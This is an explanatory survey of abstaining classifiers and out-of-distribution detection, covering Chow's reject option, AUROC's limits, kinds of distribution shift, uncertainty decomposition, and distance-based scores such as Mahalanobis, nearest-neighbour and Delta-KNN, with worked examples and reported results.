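# Abstaining on out-of-distribution inputs: setting an uncertainty cutoff from calibration data without test labels

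## Abstaining classifiers and what "out of distribution" means

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers always answer, but an abstaining classifier can withhold its answer so that a person or a slower system can take over. This option matters most when the inputs in use differ from the data developers used to build and check the model, for example because a hospital has replaced its scanner or callers have an accent that the training recordings lack. Such inputs are out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that they come from a different probability distribution than the developers' data. Inputs from the same distribution are in-distribution. OOD detection is the task of flagging OOD inputs, while OOD generalisation is the effort to build models that classify them correctly. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) treats the two as different problems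 with very different methods.

### The parts, in one example

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, trained small networks on top of open language models to label film reviews as positive or negative, then tested them on social media posts. Training and calibration used 18,000 labelled reviews in total. The test sets held another 1,583 reviews and 4,750 posts, and the posts were split evenly between positive and negative, so random guessing would score 50% on them. The version on top of Phi-3.5, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, labelled 96% of the reviews correctly but only 59% of the posts. A version on top of the larger Mixtral 8x7B, with a different final layer, scored 96% and 77%. Phi-3.5 on its own, with only a prompt asking whether the review was positive, scored 91% and 76%. The extra training therefore raised Phi-3.5's accuracy by five points on reviews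 but lowered it by seventeen on posts, a loss that testing on reviews alone would not have revealed.

The training data are the labelled reviews from which the developer fits the model. The calibration data are further labelled reviews from the same source, which the developer holds back for setting the cutoff. For each incoming text $x$ the system computes a prediction $\hat y(x)$ and a score $s(x)$, a number that rises as the text becomes less familiar. One possible score is the distance between the network's internal representation of the text and that of the nearest training review. The developer fixes a cutoff $t$ in advance, and the system then follows the rule

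$$m(x)=\begin{cases}\hat y(x) & \text{if } s(x)\le t\\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } s(x)>t.\end{cases}$$

Some methods use a confidence instead, which is high for familiar inputs. The inequality then turns round and nothing else changes.

Developers usually have to choose $t$ without test labels, meaning that nobody has labeled the incoming texts with their correct sentiment or marked which of them are posts. The calibration reviews do have correct sentiment labels, so a developer can try a cutoff on them and measure how many reviews it rejects and how often the model is right on the rest.

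Whether those counts carry over to new texts depends on whether the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If 999 calibration reviews and one new review are exchangeable, the new review has a one in a thousand chance of getting the highest score (ignoring ties), whichever score is used and however the scores are distributed. The same probability is not guaranteed for a social media post, because it may not be exchangeable with the reviews.

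### Chow's reject option

The idea of a classifier that can decline to answer predates the current interest in OOD inputs. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, which worn print and electrical noise often distort. One aim was to make as few errors as possible for a given rejection rate. In 1970, Chow worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate.

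Chow's rule chooses between answering and abstaining by picking the option with the lower expected loss. Let a wrong answer have a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of $c$, with $c$ below one half. If the most probable class has probability $p_{\max}$, answering with it has an expected loss of $1-p_{\max}$, which is lower than the loss from abstaining exactly when $p_{\max}>1-c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two classes and $c=0.2$, where the classifier answers "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 0.8, answers "negative" when it is below 0.2, and abstains in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision.

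All this assumes the probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. We should expect such errors on social media posts because the film-review model learned its probabilities from reviews. A model can assign a probability of 0.97 to "positive" for a post about a football match, and Chow's rule will accept the answer.

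*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection covers regions where the model cannot recover the right relation between input and label, either because the classes overlap or because the type of model is too simple. Novelty rejection covers inputs that are too unlike the training data. The design of the system limits which kind of rejection it can perform. A filter that uses only the input and the training data, not the model's output, is in practice good only for novelty rejection.

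### Counting errors, and what AUROC leaves out

Suppose 1,000 reviews and 1,000 posts arrive, and the cutoff rejects 50 reviews and 700 posts. The 50 rejected reviews are false alarms, a rate of 5%, and the 300 accepted posts are misses, a rate of 30%. The acceptance rate, the share of inputs the model answers, is 1,250 out of 2,000, or 62.5%. Suppose also that the model is right on 96% of the accepted reviews and 59% of the accepted posts, the figures Schmaltz found for the Phi-3.5 version without any rejection. It then gets 1,089 of its 1,250 answers right, a selective accuracy of 87%, compared with 77.5% if it had answered everything.

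The acceptance rate is $P(s(X)\le t)$, and the selective accuracy is $P(\hat y(X)=Y \mid s(X)\le t)$. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, call the acceptance rate "coverage", as much of the literature does, and describe the usual tradeoff, in which a stricter cutoff can lower the error among accepted inputs but yields fewer answers. Selective accuracy also depends on the mix of inputs. If there were only 100 posts among the 1,000 reviews, the same cutoff and the same two error rates would give a selective accuracy of about 95%.

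Papers on OOD detection mostly report a different number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of in-distribution inputs falsely rejected at every possible cutoff. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input has a higher score than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. A score no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1.

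AUROC is useful for comparing scores because it needs no cutoff, but for the same reason it can't supply one. It depends only on the order of the scores, so adding ten to every score leaves it unchanged but makes the old cutoff useless. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) points out that even an AUROC of 1 shows only that at least one cutoff separates the in-distribution and OOD test sets without error. The gap between their scores may be very narrow, and finding it takes OOD examples.

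Their experiment with ODIN, a score that adjusts a classifier's highest class probability, indicates how large the problem is. The classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet (everyday objects), LSUN (scenes) and SVHN (house numbers).

| | Tiny ImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.991 | 0.979 | 0.899 |
| Misses, cutoff with 5% false alarms | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
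| Misses, cutoff with 19.6% false alarms | 0.5% | 1.9% | 17.0% |

Despite an AUROC of 0.90, the detector accepted half of the house numbers at the stricter limit on false alarms. At the looser limit, it accepted only 17% of them but rejected nearly a fifth of the familiar photographs. AUROC is the same for both cutoffs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object to the common practice of choosing a new cutoff for each OOD test set, which is impossible in deployment. They warn that papers differ on whether "positive" means in-distribution or OOD, so a "false positive rate" can refer to different errors in different papers.

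Cutoffs also transfer poorly between models. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection From Semantic Similarity Scores* (2020) found that the scores of in-distribution data varied significantly between training runs, and recommended a majority vote over five runs. A high AUROC sometimes reflects something other than the shift of interest. In *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and reward, one detector reached an AUROC of 0.81 on undisturbed runs of a lunar-landing game when the researchers labelled the later part of each run as anomalous. When they compared scores from the same time steps, its AUROC across the benchmark was 0.54.

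### Kinds of shift

We can describe more exactly what changes between calibration and use in terms of the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, and the distribution of labels given an input, $P(Y\mid X)$.

Under covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. The move from reviews to posts is mostly covariate shift, because the topics, style and length differ but the same text usually keeps the same label. There are exceptions, such as the word "sick", which may be criticism in a review and praise in a post. A change in $P(Y\mid X)$, where the same input gets a different label, is concept shift. No score that depends on the input alone can detect it, since the input may be identical before and after the shift. Schmaltz says that handling concept shift takes information from outside the method.

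Label shift is a change in the class frequencies $P(Y)$ while the distribution of inputs within each class, $P(X\mid Y)$, stays the same. For example, a bad year for cinema might raise the share of negative film reviews from 50% to 80%, even though each review would look familiar on its own.

An input can also be out of distribution because its true class is not one the model can predict, which is often called semantic shift. The dataset of posts that Schmaltz reused had a third class, neutral, which Schmaltz removed before testing. If the neutral posts had stayed in, a two-class classifier would have misclassified all of them.

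Researchers call new inputs near OOD if they resemble the familiar ones in some respect, and far OOD if they are more distinct. Posts are fairly near to film reviews. For a far case, Schmaltz shuffled the texts at random and kept their labels. Researchers have no agreed scale for this distance or point at which OOD begins. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs step by step. A classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% at a brightness factor of 1 to 80.4% at 2, 55.2% at 3 and 37.9% at 4. Guérin and colleagues saw no clear way to choose the factor at which a photograph stops being in-distribution.

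### Two kinds of uncertainty

Abstention also involves uncertainty, which the literature divides into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data. For example, the review "Exactly what you would expect from this director" could come from an admirer or a detractor, and more reviews would not settle which. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance that more data or a better model could remove. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys attempts to formalize this distinction. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), "epistemic" in machine learning usually refers to uncertainty about the model's parameters after training.

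A common formula splits the total. Let $\Theta$ stand for the uncertain parameters and $H$ for entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty). Then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\Theta[p(y\mid x,\Theta)]\big)=\mathbb{E}_\Theta\big[H(p(y\mid x,\Theta))\big]+I(Y;\Theta),$$

where the left side is the total, the average entropy on the right is the aleatoric part, and the mutual information $I$ is the epistemic part. Take ten models trained on the same reviews. If all ten give a text a 50% chance of being positive, the total is 1 bit and all of it is aleatoric. If five are certain that it is positive and five are certain that it is negative, the average prediction is again 50% and the total is again 1 bit, but now all of it is epistemic.

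The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less clear than the formula suggests. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) shows that an extra feature can separate overlapping classes, which lowers the aleatoric part, while also leaving more empty space between data points, which raises the epistemic part. In the film-review example, giving the model the reviewer's star rating removes the ambiguity in the line about the director. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) argues more generally that which uncertainty counts as reducible depends on what one counts as knowledge. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites recent doubts about whether the two parts can be cleanly separated in large models.

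Epistemic uncertainty does not work as a definition of "out of distribution". Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that with unlimited reviews to train on, the model's parameters would settle and its epistemic uncertainty would vanish. Posts would still come from a different distribution than the reviews.

### Origin, sparseness and error

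Much of the confusion about OOD detection comes from treating three questions as one: whether the input comes from another distribution, whether it lies where the data are sparse, and whether the model is likely to be wrong on it.

Where an input came from is a fact that the input itself may not disclose. "Loved it" could be a post or a complete review. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{in}\mid x)}=\frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{in})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{in})}.$$

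The developer's data provide information only about $p(x\mid\text{in})$. The ratio also depends on which other sources exist and how often inputs come from them, and Li and colleagues stress that the density of the familiar data does not determine it alone.

Sparseness depends only on $p(x\mid\text{in})$, so a developer can at least try to estimate it. Whether an input lies in a sparse region depends on how the input is represented, because a change of coordinates changes densities, though not the ratio above. In high dimensions, almost everything is also far from the data in some sense. Guérin and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun that even ordinary test images, which everyone counts as in-distribution, almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training images, the set of all their weighted averages.

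The likelihood of error depends on the model as well as the input. Guérin and colleagues define a model's scope as the set of inputs it labels correctly, and call all other inputs out-of-model-scope. Retraining the model can change its scope even when the data stay the same.

Four cases pull the questions apart.

| Input | From another distribution? | Where data are sparse? | Model likely wrong? |
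|---|---|---|---|
| A film review in verse, from the usual site | No | Yes | Hard to say |
| A handwritten digit halfway between 4 and 9, from the training source | No | Not necessarily | About half the time |
| An airplane shown to a cat-dog classifier | Yes | Among the pictures, yes; in the model's features, perhaps not | Always |
| A photograph at twice the normal brightness | Yes | Somewhat | About one time in five |

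The review in verse is a genuine review of a rare kind. Li and colleagues assign such inputs to anomaly detection because they still belong to the training distribution, though to a sparse part of it. Rejecting the review as out of distribution is therefore a false alarm, though perhaps a prudent one, because the model has seen few others like it. If a cutoff on sparseness rejects 5% of in-distribution inputs, the rejected inputs will tend to come from people who write unusually.

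The digit is the kind of case Chow considered. Its uncertainty is aleatoric, so a rule based on class probabilities detects it, while a distance score may well classify it as familiar. Developers go wrong when they treat low confidence as a sign that an input is out of distribution. Li and colleagues, for instance, found that a model's uncertainty was much the same for ImageNet photographs that fit several labels as for photographs of new classes.

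A classifier trained to separate cats from dogs may label a picture of an airplane "dog" with high confidence. Its training did not reward features that distinguish airplanes from both animals, so the model may respond to anything in the picture that was associated with dogs in the training data. Neither available label is correct, so in this case an out-of-distribution input does imply an error.

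A classifier can be right about an out-of-distribution input. The classifier of Guérin and colleagues still got 80.4% of photographs right when their brightness was changed by a factor of 2, so a detector that rejected all of them would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. Fisch and colleagues make the same point about input shifts in general, which they call neither necessary nor sufficient for predicting accuracy.

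Guérin and colleagues also tested how useful a perfect OOD detector would be. They simulated one using the known origin of each image, for 27 OOD sets and two networks. On the sets with new classes, it never discarded a correct answer, because the model had no correct answers on the new images. But in most of the experiments it missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. With altered images, it missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct answers. They conclude that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they catch. That seems right, though their own definition of scope also has a weakness, because it counts a lucky guess as a success. A developer needs to know how often the model is right on a group of similar inputs, so standards such as index-conditional calibration set a required accuracy for the accepted answers within each class.

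The film-review classifier shows why the distinction matters. Given 1,000 reviews and 1,000 posts, a detector that rejected every post and accepted every review would still let through about 40 wrong labels on reviews with either version of the model. It would also discard about 770 correct labels on posts with the Mixtral version, many of which users would have wanted, and 590 with the Phi-3.5 version, where random guessing would get 500 right on average.

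## Scores from distance and similarity to the training data

The rule for abstaining works with any score $s(x)$. An obvious choice is the distance from the new input to the training data, on the assumption that a classifier is less reliable far from the examples it learned from. A developer first has to decide which space to measure this distance in.

### Measuring inside the network

Film reviews differ in length, so there is no obvious way to subtract one from another. Photographs of equal size can be subtracted pixel by pixel, but the result means little, because moving a picture of a cat slightly to the left changes most of its pixel values. A grey cat on a grey sofa may also be closer in pixels to a grey truck than to a black cat. Diers and Pigorsch (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods*, point out that the popular outlier detection algorithms suit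 tables of numbers, so a developer has to transform images before applying them.

A trained network provides such a transformation. Each layer turns the input into a list of numbers, called features. Most distance scores use the features $z=f(x)$ from the penultimate layer, the last one before the class scores. This layer has 512 features in ResNet-18 and 2,048 in ResNet-50, two common image classifiers. Training tends to move inputs of the same class close together in feature space, so distances there depend more on content and less on the position of the cat.

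Distance scores use the model's features instead of its class probabilities. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* that these probabilities can be high for abnormal inputs that lie far from the decision boundary. The football post with a 0.97 probability of being "positive" may have features far from those of every film review, but the probability does not reflect that distance.

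### The Mahalanobis distance

Ordinary (Euclidean) distance treats a step of one unit the same way in every direction. If one feature varies widely among reviews and another hardly at all, a step of one unit is unremarkable in the first and very unusual in the second. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by dividing by the variation in each direction. Lee and colleagues compute it in three steps. They run all training examples through the network, take the mean $\mu_c$ of the features in each class, and estimate one covariance matrix that all classes share:

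$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top .$$

The score of a new input is its squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$s_{\mathrm{M}}(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

The justification is that if the features of every class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the form that a standard classifier computes in its last layer. Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained classifier might be Gaussian too. They had some indirect evidence, since assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the original classifier. But a classifier can have this kind of last layer without having Gaussian features, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep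 Nearest Neighbors*, found that the features they examined failed a standard test of normality in every class.

Lee and colleagues' best-known result depended on two refinements to the plain Mahalanobis score. With a ResNet trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and a cutoff that gave 5% false alarms, the plain score detected 55% of the SVHN house numbers, compared with 32% for the highest class probability and 87% for ODIN. Detection rose to 96% after they made a small change to each input to lower its distance and combined the scores from several layers in a weighted sum, with weights fitted on validation samples.

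The method needs little storage. For 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, the means and the matrix come to about six million numbers. The matrix has to be inverted only once, which takes on the order of $D^3$ operations for $D$ features, but the inversion can be numerically unstable.

### The relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, investigated why the Mahalanobis distance does badly on OOD inputs that resemble in-distribution ones. The squared distance is a sum with one term per dimension, $\sum_d l_d^2/\lambda_d$, where $l_d$ is the offset from the mean along the $d$-th axis of the covariance matrix and $\lambda_d$ is the variance in that direction. For an in-distribution input, each term averages about 1. With 512 Gaussian dimensions, the total averages 512 and has a standard deviation of 32.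 If an input is unusual in only one dimension, by three standard deviations, that dimension contributes about 9 to the total, which is too little to stand out from the ordinary variation.

Ren and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD set. The two sets differed in the 120 dimensions with the largest variance and looked alike in the rest. Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all training data regardless of class, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, and subtract the distance to it:

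$$s_{\mathrm{RM}}(x)=\min_c\big[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big]-(z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0).$$

In a dimension that does not separate the classes, the two Gaussians are nearly the same and their terms cancel. This cancellation raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.811. In a simulation where the OOD data differed in exactly one dimension, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1.

The relative version needs one more mean and one more matrix, and the gain depends on the network. Ren and colleagues used features from BERT, an early language model, to detect requests to a dialogue system that fell outside its known topics. The relative version scored 0.920 and the plain one 0.755. After they fine-tuned BERT on the known topics, the two were nearly level, at 0.976 and 0.979, perhaps because fine-tuning had removed the shared dimensions. In their genetic-sequence classifier, by contrast, the AUROC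 of the plain score fell from 0.66 to 0.53 during training, while test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. A developer who picks the most accurate version of a model may therefore pick one whose distance score is worse at detecting out-of-distribution inputs.

### The distance to the k-th nearest neighbor

Sun and colleagues dropped the Gaussian assumption altogether. They store the features of the training examples, scale each list to length 1, and score a new input by the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbor among them:

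$$s_{k\mathrm{NN}}(x)=\lVert \bar z-\bar z_{(k)}\rVert,\qquad \bar z=z/\lVert z\rVert .$$

The distance to the $k$th nearest training example gives an indirect estimate of density. The estimated density at $\bar z$ is $k/(nV)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $V$ is the volume of the smallest ball around $\bar z$ that contains $k$ of them. A larger ball means there are fewer examples nearby, so the estimate is lower. Other methods model the density directly or compare several models. The similarity and distance terms of the SDM estimator also rely on comparisons with training examples.

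Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 was essential because in-distribution images tend to have longer vectors than OOD images, so the raw distances between in-distribution images can also be large. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, scaling cut the miss rate by 61 percentage points at a cutoff with 5% false alarms. The same scaling also helps the Mahalanobis score. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) describes this version, called Mahalanobis++.

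Which of the two kinds of score works better depends heavily on the data. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way, the neighbor score missed 29% of OOD images on average and Mahalanobis missed 38%. But Mahalanobis was better on three of the five OOD sets, including the house numbers, where it missed 9% against 28%. On ImageNet, Mahalanobis did much worse, with an average AUROC of 0.55 against 0.84 for the neighbor score. On two of the four OOD sets its AUROC was about 0.42, which means the scenes tended to score as more familiar than the ImageNet photographs.

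Storing the neighbors takes more memory, about 8 gigabytes for a million images with 2,048 features each. Speed is less of a problem. Sun and colleagues measured 10 milliseconds per image, including 7 for the network itself, compared with 36 for Mahalanobis. When they kept a random 1% of the training images and reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10, detection was nearly as good and took no measurable extra time.

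They also proved that a cutoff on this distance gives the best possible decisions, assuming OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where the density of familiar features is low. This assumption supplies the missing $p(x\mid\text{OOD})$ in Bayes' rule, but it excludes the hard cases, in which OOD inputs have the same features as familiar ones.

### Three texts that the scores rank differently

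Suppose a network has two features and was trained on eight reviews. The positive ones are at $(2,2)$, $(2,-2)$, $(4,2)$ and $(4,-2)$, and the negative ones at $(-2,2)$, $(-2,-2)$, $(-4,2)$ and $(-4,-2)$. The class means are $(3,0)$ and $(-3,0)$. Within each class, the variance is 1 in $z_1$ and 4 in $z_2$, and across all eight reviews it is 10 and 4. The Mahalanobis score of a text at $(z_1,z_2)$ is therefore $\min\{(z_1-3)^2,(z_1+3)^2\}+z_2^2/4$. The relative version subtracts $z_1^2/10+z_2^2/4$, so it no longer depends on $z_2$.

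| New text | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor, unscaled | Nearest neighbor, scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at (3, 0) | 0 | −0.9 | 2.24 | 0.46 |
| B at (0, 2) | 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.77 |
| C at (3, 7) | 12.25 | −0.9 | 5.10 | 0.38 |

No two columns rank the texts in the same order. Text A has a Mahalanobis score of zero because it is at a class mean, although no training review is there. Text B is halfway between the classes, which makes it the least familiar text by the relative score and the most familiar by the unscaled neighbor distance. Text C is far from all the training data, but its direction from the origin is close to that of the review at $(2,2)$, so it is the most familiar text after scaling.

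Which score is right depends on what the vertical feature measures, so it can't be determined from the eight reviews alone. If the feature rises with length, C may be a long positive review, and rejecting it would be a false alarm. If the feature rises with slang, C may well be a social media post.

### Distance to right answers and to wrong ones

All these scores treat the training examples as equally good evidence, including those that the model gets wrong. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, separate the examples the model gets right from those it gets wrong. They start from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses, which here are that the model's answer is right and that it is wrong. Let $p_c(x)$ be the density of inputs on which the model is right, and $p_w(x)$ the density of those on which it is wrong. According to the lemma, a cutoff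 on the ratio $p_c(x)/p_w(x)$ accepts the fewest wrong answers of all rules that reject the same share of right answers.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is right equal this ratio times a constant, so ranking inputs by the ratio is the same as ranking them by the probability that the model is right, as Chow's rule already does. The new part is using distances instead of the model's own probabilities to make the estimate.

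Delta-MDS fits two sets of Gaussians, one to the training examples that the model labels correctly (means $\mu_c^{+}$, covariance $\Sigma^{+}$) and one to those that it gets wrong ($\mu_c^{-}$, $\Sigma^{-}$). Delta-KNN uses the distances $u_1,\dots,u_k$ to the nearest correctly labelled examples and $v_1,\dots,v_k$ to the nearest mislabelled ones. With the sign turned so that a high score means abstain, the two are

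$$s_{\Delta\mathrm{MDS}}=\min_c (z-\mu_c^{+})^\top(\Sigma^{+})^{-1}(z-\mu_c^{+})-\min_c (z-\mu_c^{-})^\top(\Sigma^{-})^{-1}(z-\mu_c^{-}),$$

$$s_{\Delta\mathrm{KNN}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\log u_i-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\log v_i .$$

Suppose the model labels all eight reviews above correctly but mislabels two more, at $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. With $k=1$ and unscaled distances, Delta-KNN gives $-0.35$ for A, $0.69$ for B and $-0.27$ for C. B is now clearly the text to reject, but C scores almost the same as A because it is far from both groups. As a text moves farther and farther away, $u$ and $v$ become nearly equal and the score approaches zero, so Delta-KNN alone is a poor way to detect inputs unlike anything in training.

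Heng and Soh prove that both scores are optimal, but under strong assumptions. Delta-MDS requires Gaussian features for both the right and the wrong answers. Delta-KNN doesn't assume a particular distribution, but the number of examples in both groups must grow without limit, with $k$ growing more slowly than either. For abstention, it matters more that $p_c$ and $p_w$ describe the inputs in use, while their estimates come from training examples. The lemma gives no guarantee if mistakes on posts occur in a different part of the feature space than mistakes on reviews. There may also be few mistakes to learn from. Ren and colleagues' genetic-sequence classifier reached a training accuracy of 99.96%, which leaves four errors per 10,000 examples.

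Heng and Soh tested the scores on mixtures of familiar and shifted images, such as sketches and corrupted photographs, and on Amazon product reviews. They computed the error among accepted inputs at each possible acceptance rate, then averaged over all rates. The table gives these average errors in percent, and lower is better. CLIP and EVA are large pre-trained image models, and DistilBERT is a small language model, tested here on shifted reviews. The logit gap is the difference between the two highest class scores before the network turns them into probabilities.

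| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 8.4 | 5.4 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Logit gap | 5.7 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 11.3 | 5.6 | 39.9 | 22.2 |
| Nearest neighbors | 9.8 | 5.6 | 36.4 | 21.3 |
| Delta-MDS | 6.5 | 4.2 | 21.1 | 14.4 |
| Delta-KNN | 5.9 | 4.3 | 25.3 | 14.2 |
| Delta-MDS plus logit gap | 5.1 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 13.9 |
| Delta-KNN plus logit gap | 5.0 | 4.0 | 16.0 | 13.8 |

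The older distance scores are poor at finding errors, and on ResNet-50 they are more than twice as bad as the highest class probability. Using the mistakes removes much of this deficit, but neither Delta score beats the logit gap on average in any of the four columns. Adding a Delta score to the logit gap gives the best results. If either score were the optimal ratio, the sum could not improve on it, so the two evidently make errors on different inputs. The Delta scores do better on images of entirely new classes. With EVA, Delta-MDS averaged 5.7% and the logit gap 6.8%.

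Delta-KNN plus the logit gap needs few labelled examples. With CLIP on ordinary ImageNet, its average error was 4.0% using all the labelled images and 4.6% using 1% of them. With 0.1%, or about one image per class, its error was 4.8%, the same as the logit gap alone.

### The case against features as evidence of origin

Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because an input can have unfamiliar features and still come from the training distribution. They divide the resulting errors into two main kinds.

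Distance scores can fail when familiar and OOD inputs have indistinguishable features. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to 95% accuracy on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it pictures of dogs. A model can tell cats from airplanes and trucks without any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

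To measure how common this is, Li and colleagues paired four ImageNet classifiers with three OOD sets: textures, plants and animals from iNaturalist, and ImageNet-OOD, which consists of new classes similar to the old ones. For each pair they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both familiar and OOD features, which no real detector has. Even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly on the difficult sets. They call the gap between its AUROC and 1 irreducible error.

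That term is a little too strong, though the dogs are still a convincing example. The oracle is limited to a flat boundary on the penultimate features. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated OOD images better than the last one, and a Mahalanobis score, whose boundary is curved, can in principle use differences in spread that a flat boundary misses.

The second kind of error occurs when the features include useful dimensions, but the score gives too much weight to irrelevant ones. Li and colleagues computed the principal components (the directions of greatest variation) of familiar and OOD features together, and kept the 32, 64, 128 or 256 that gave the best Mahalanobis score. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers among the four classifiers, this closed nearly the whole gap to the oracle. But finding these dimensions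 requires OOD examples, and the dimensions differ between OOD sets. The 32 components that helped most with ImageNet-OOD made the same score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist pictures.

The relative Mahalanobis distance is meant to identify the useful dimensions using only familiar data. In tests by Li and colleagues, it helped the ResNets on ImageNet-OOD but made little difference or did harm for the vision transformers. They also found that describing the familiar data more accurately can worsen detection. When they gradually replaced the estimated covariance of ResNet-50 features with the identity matrix, which fits those features less well, detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily.

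Other remedies gave mixed results. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the highest class probability helped with textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets. Training on sample outliers improved the detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than ten points. Switching to class probabilities does not avoid the overlap, because the network computes them from the same features. For BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, class probabilities and related scores failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs from a different collection based on image captions, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

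### What defenders can answer

One answer is that the features keep improving, since a network that has learned thousands of categories is more likely to retain the difference between a cat and a dog. Li and colleagues agree that extensive pre-training generally helps, though some of the improvement comes from pre-training data that contain images like the supposedly OOD ones. Even their largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had what they call an irreducible error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD, and most of the remaining gap came from irrelevant features.

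Adjusting the distance measure or the features can recover some of the loss. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that adjusting the covariance matrix raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis score on near-OOD images from 0.69 to 0.80 with a ResNet-18. *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports gains from pulling extreme training features towards the center before measuring distances. These improvements are substantial on benchmarks, but neither method helps when the features of dogs and cats coincide.

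The best answer is to score inputs by how likely the model is to get them wrong, instead of by where they come from. Guérin and colleagues similarly advise judging detectors by the errors they catch. Heng and Soh's method scores likely errors, and this meets much of the objection about irrelevant features, because the model's mistakes give some information about which directions matter. They measure success by errors among accepted answers, so accepting a sketch that the model labels correctly doesn't count against a score. Overlapping features are still a problem. If a dog's features lie among those of correctly labelled cats, the model will call it a cat and its Delta score will still be reassuring.

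### Tests on language models

A language model computes a list of features for every token (a word or piece of a word), so a developer has to reduce many lists to one score for the whole text. A common solution is to average the lists. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), a filter that screens prompts for safety, averages the token features from the second-to-last layer. It fits one mean to safe prompts and another to unsafe ones, and flags prompts that are far from both.

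Averaging token features can erase differences needed to detect OOD inputs. If one text has token features of $+1$ and $-1$ and another has $0$ and $0$, both average to $0$. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives a similar toy example, in which the Mahalanobis distance between averages does not separate familiar sequences from OOD ones. *VLA-FAIL* (2026), which monitors robots controlled by vision-language models, computes a separate Mahalanobis distance at each token position and takes the largest. It found that separate distances worked better.

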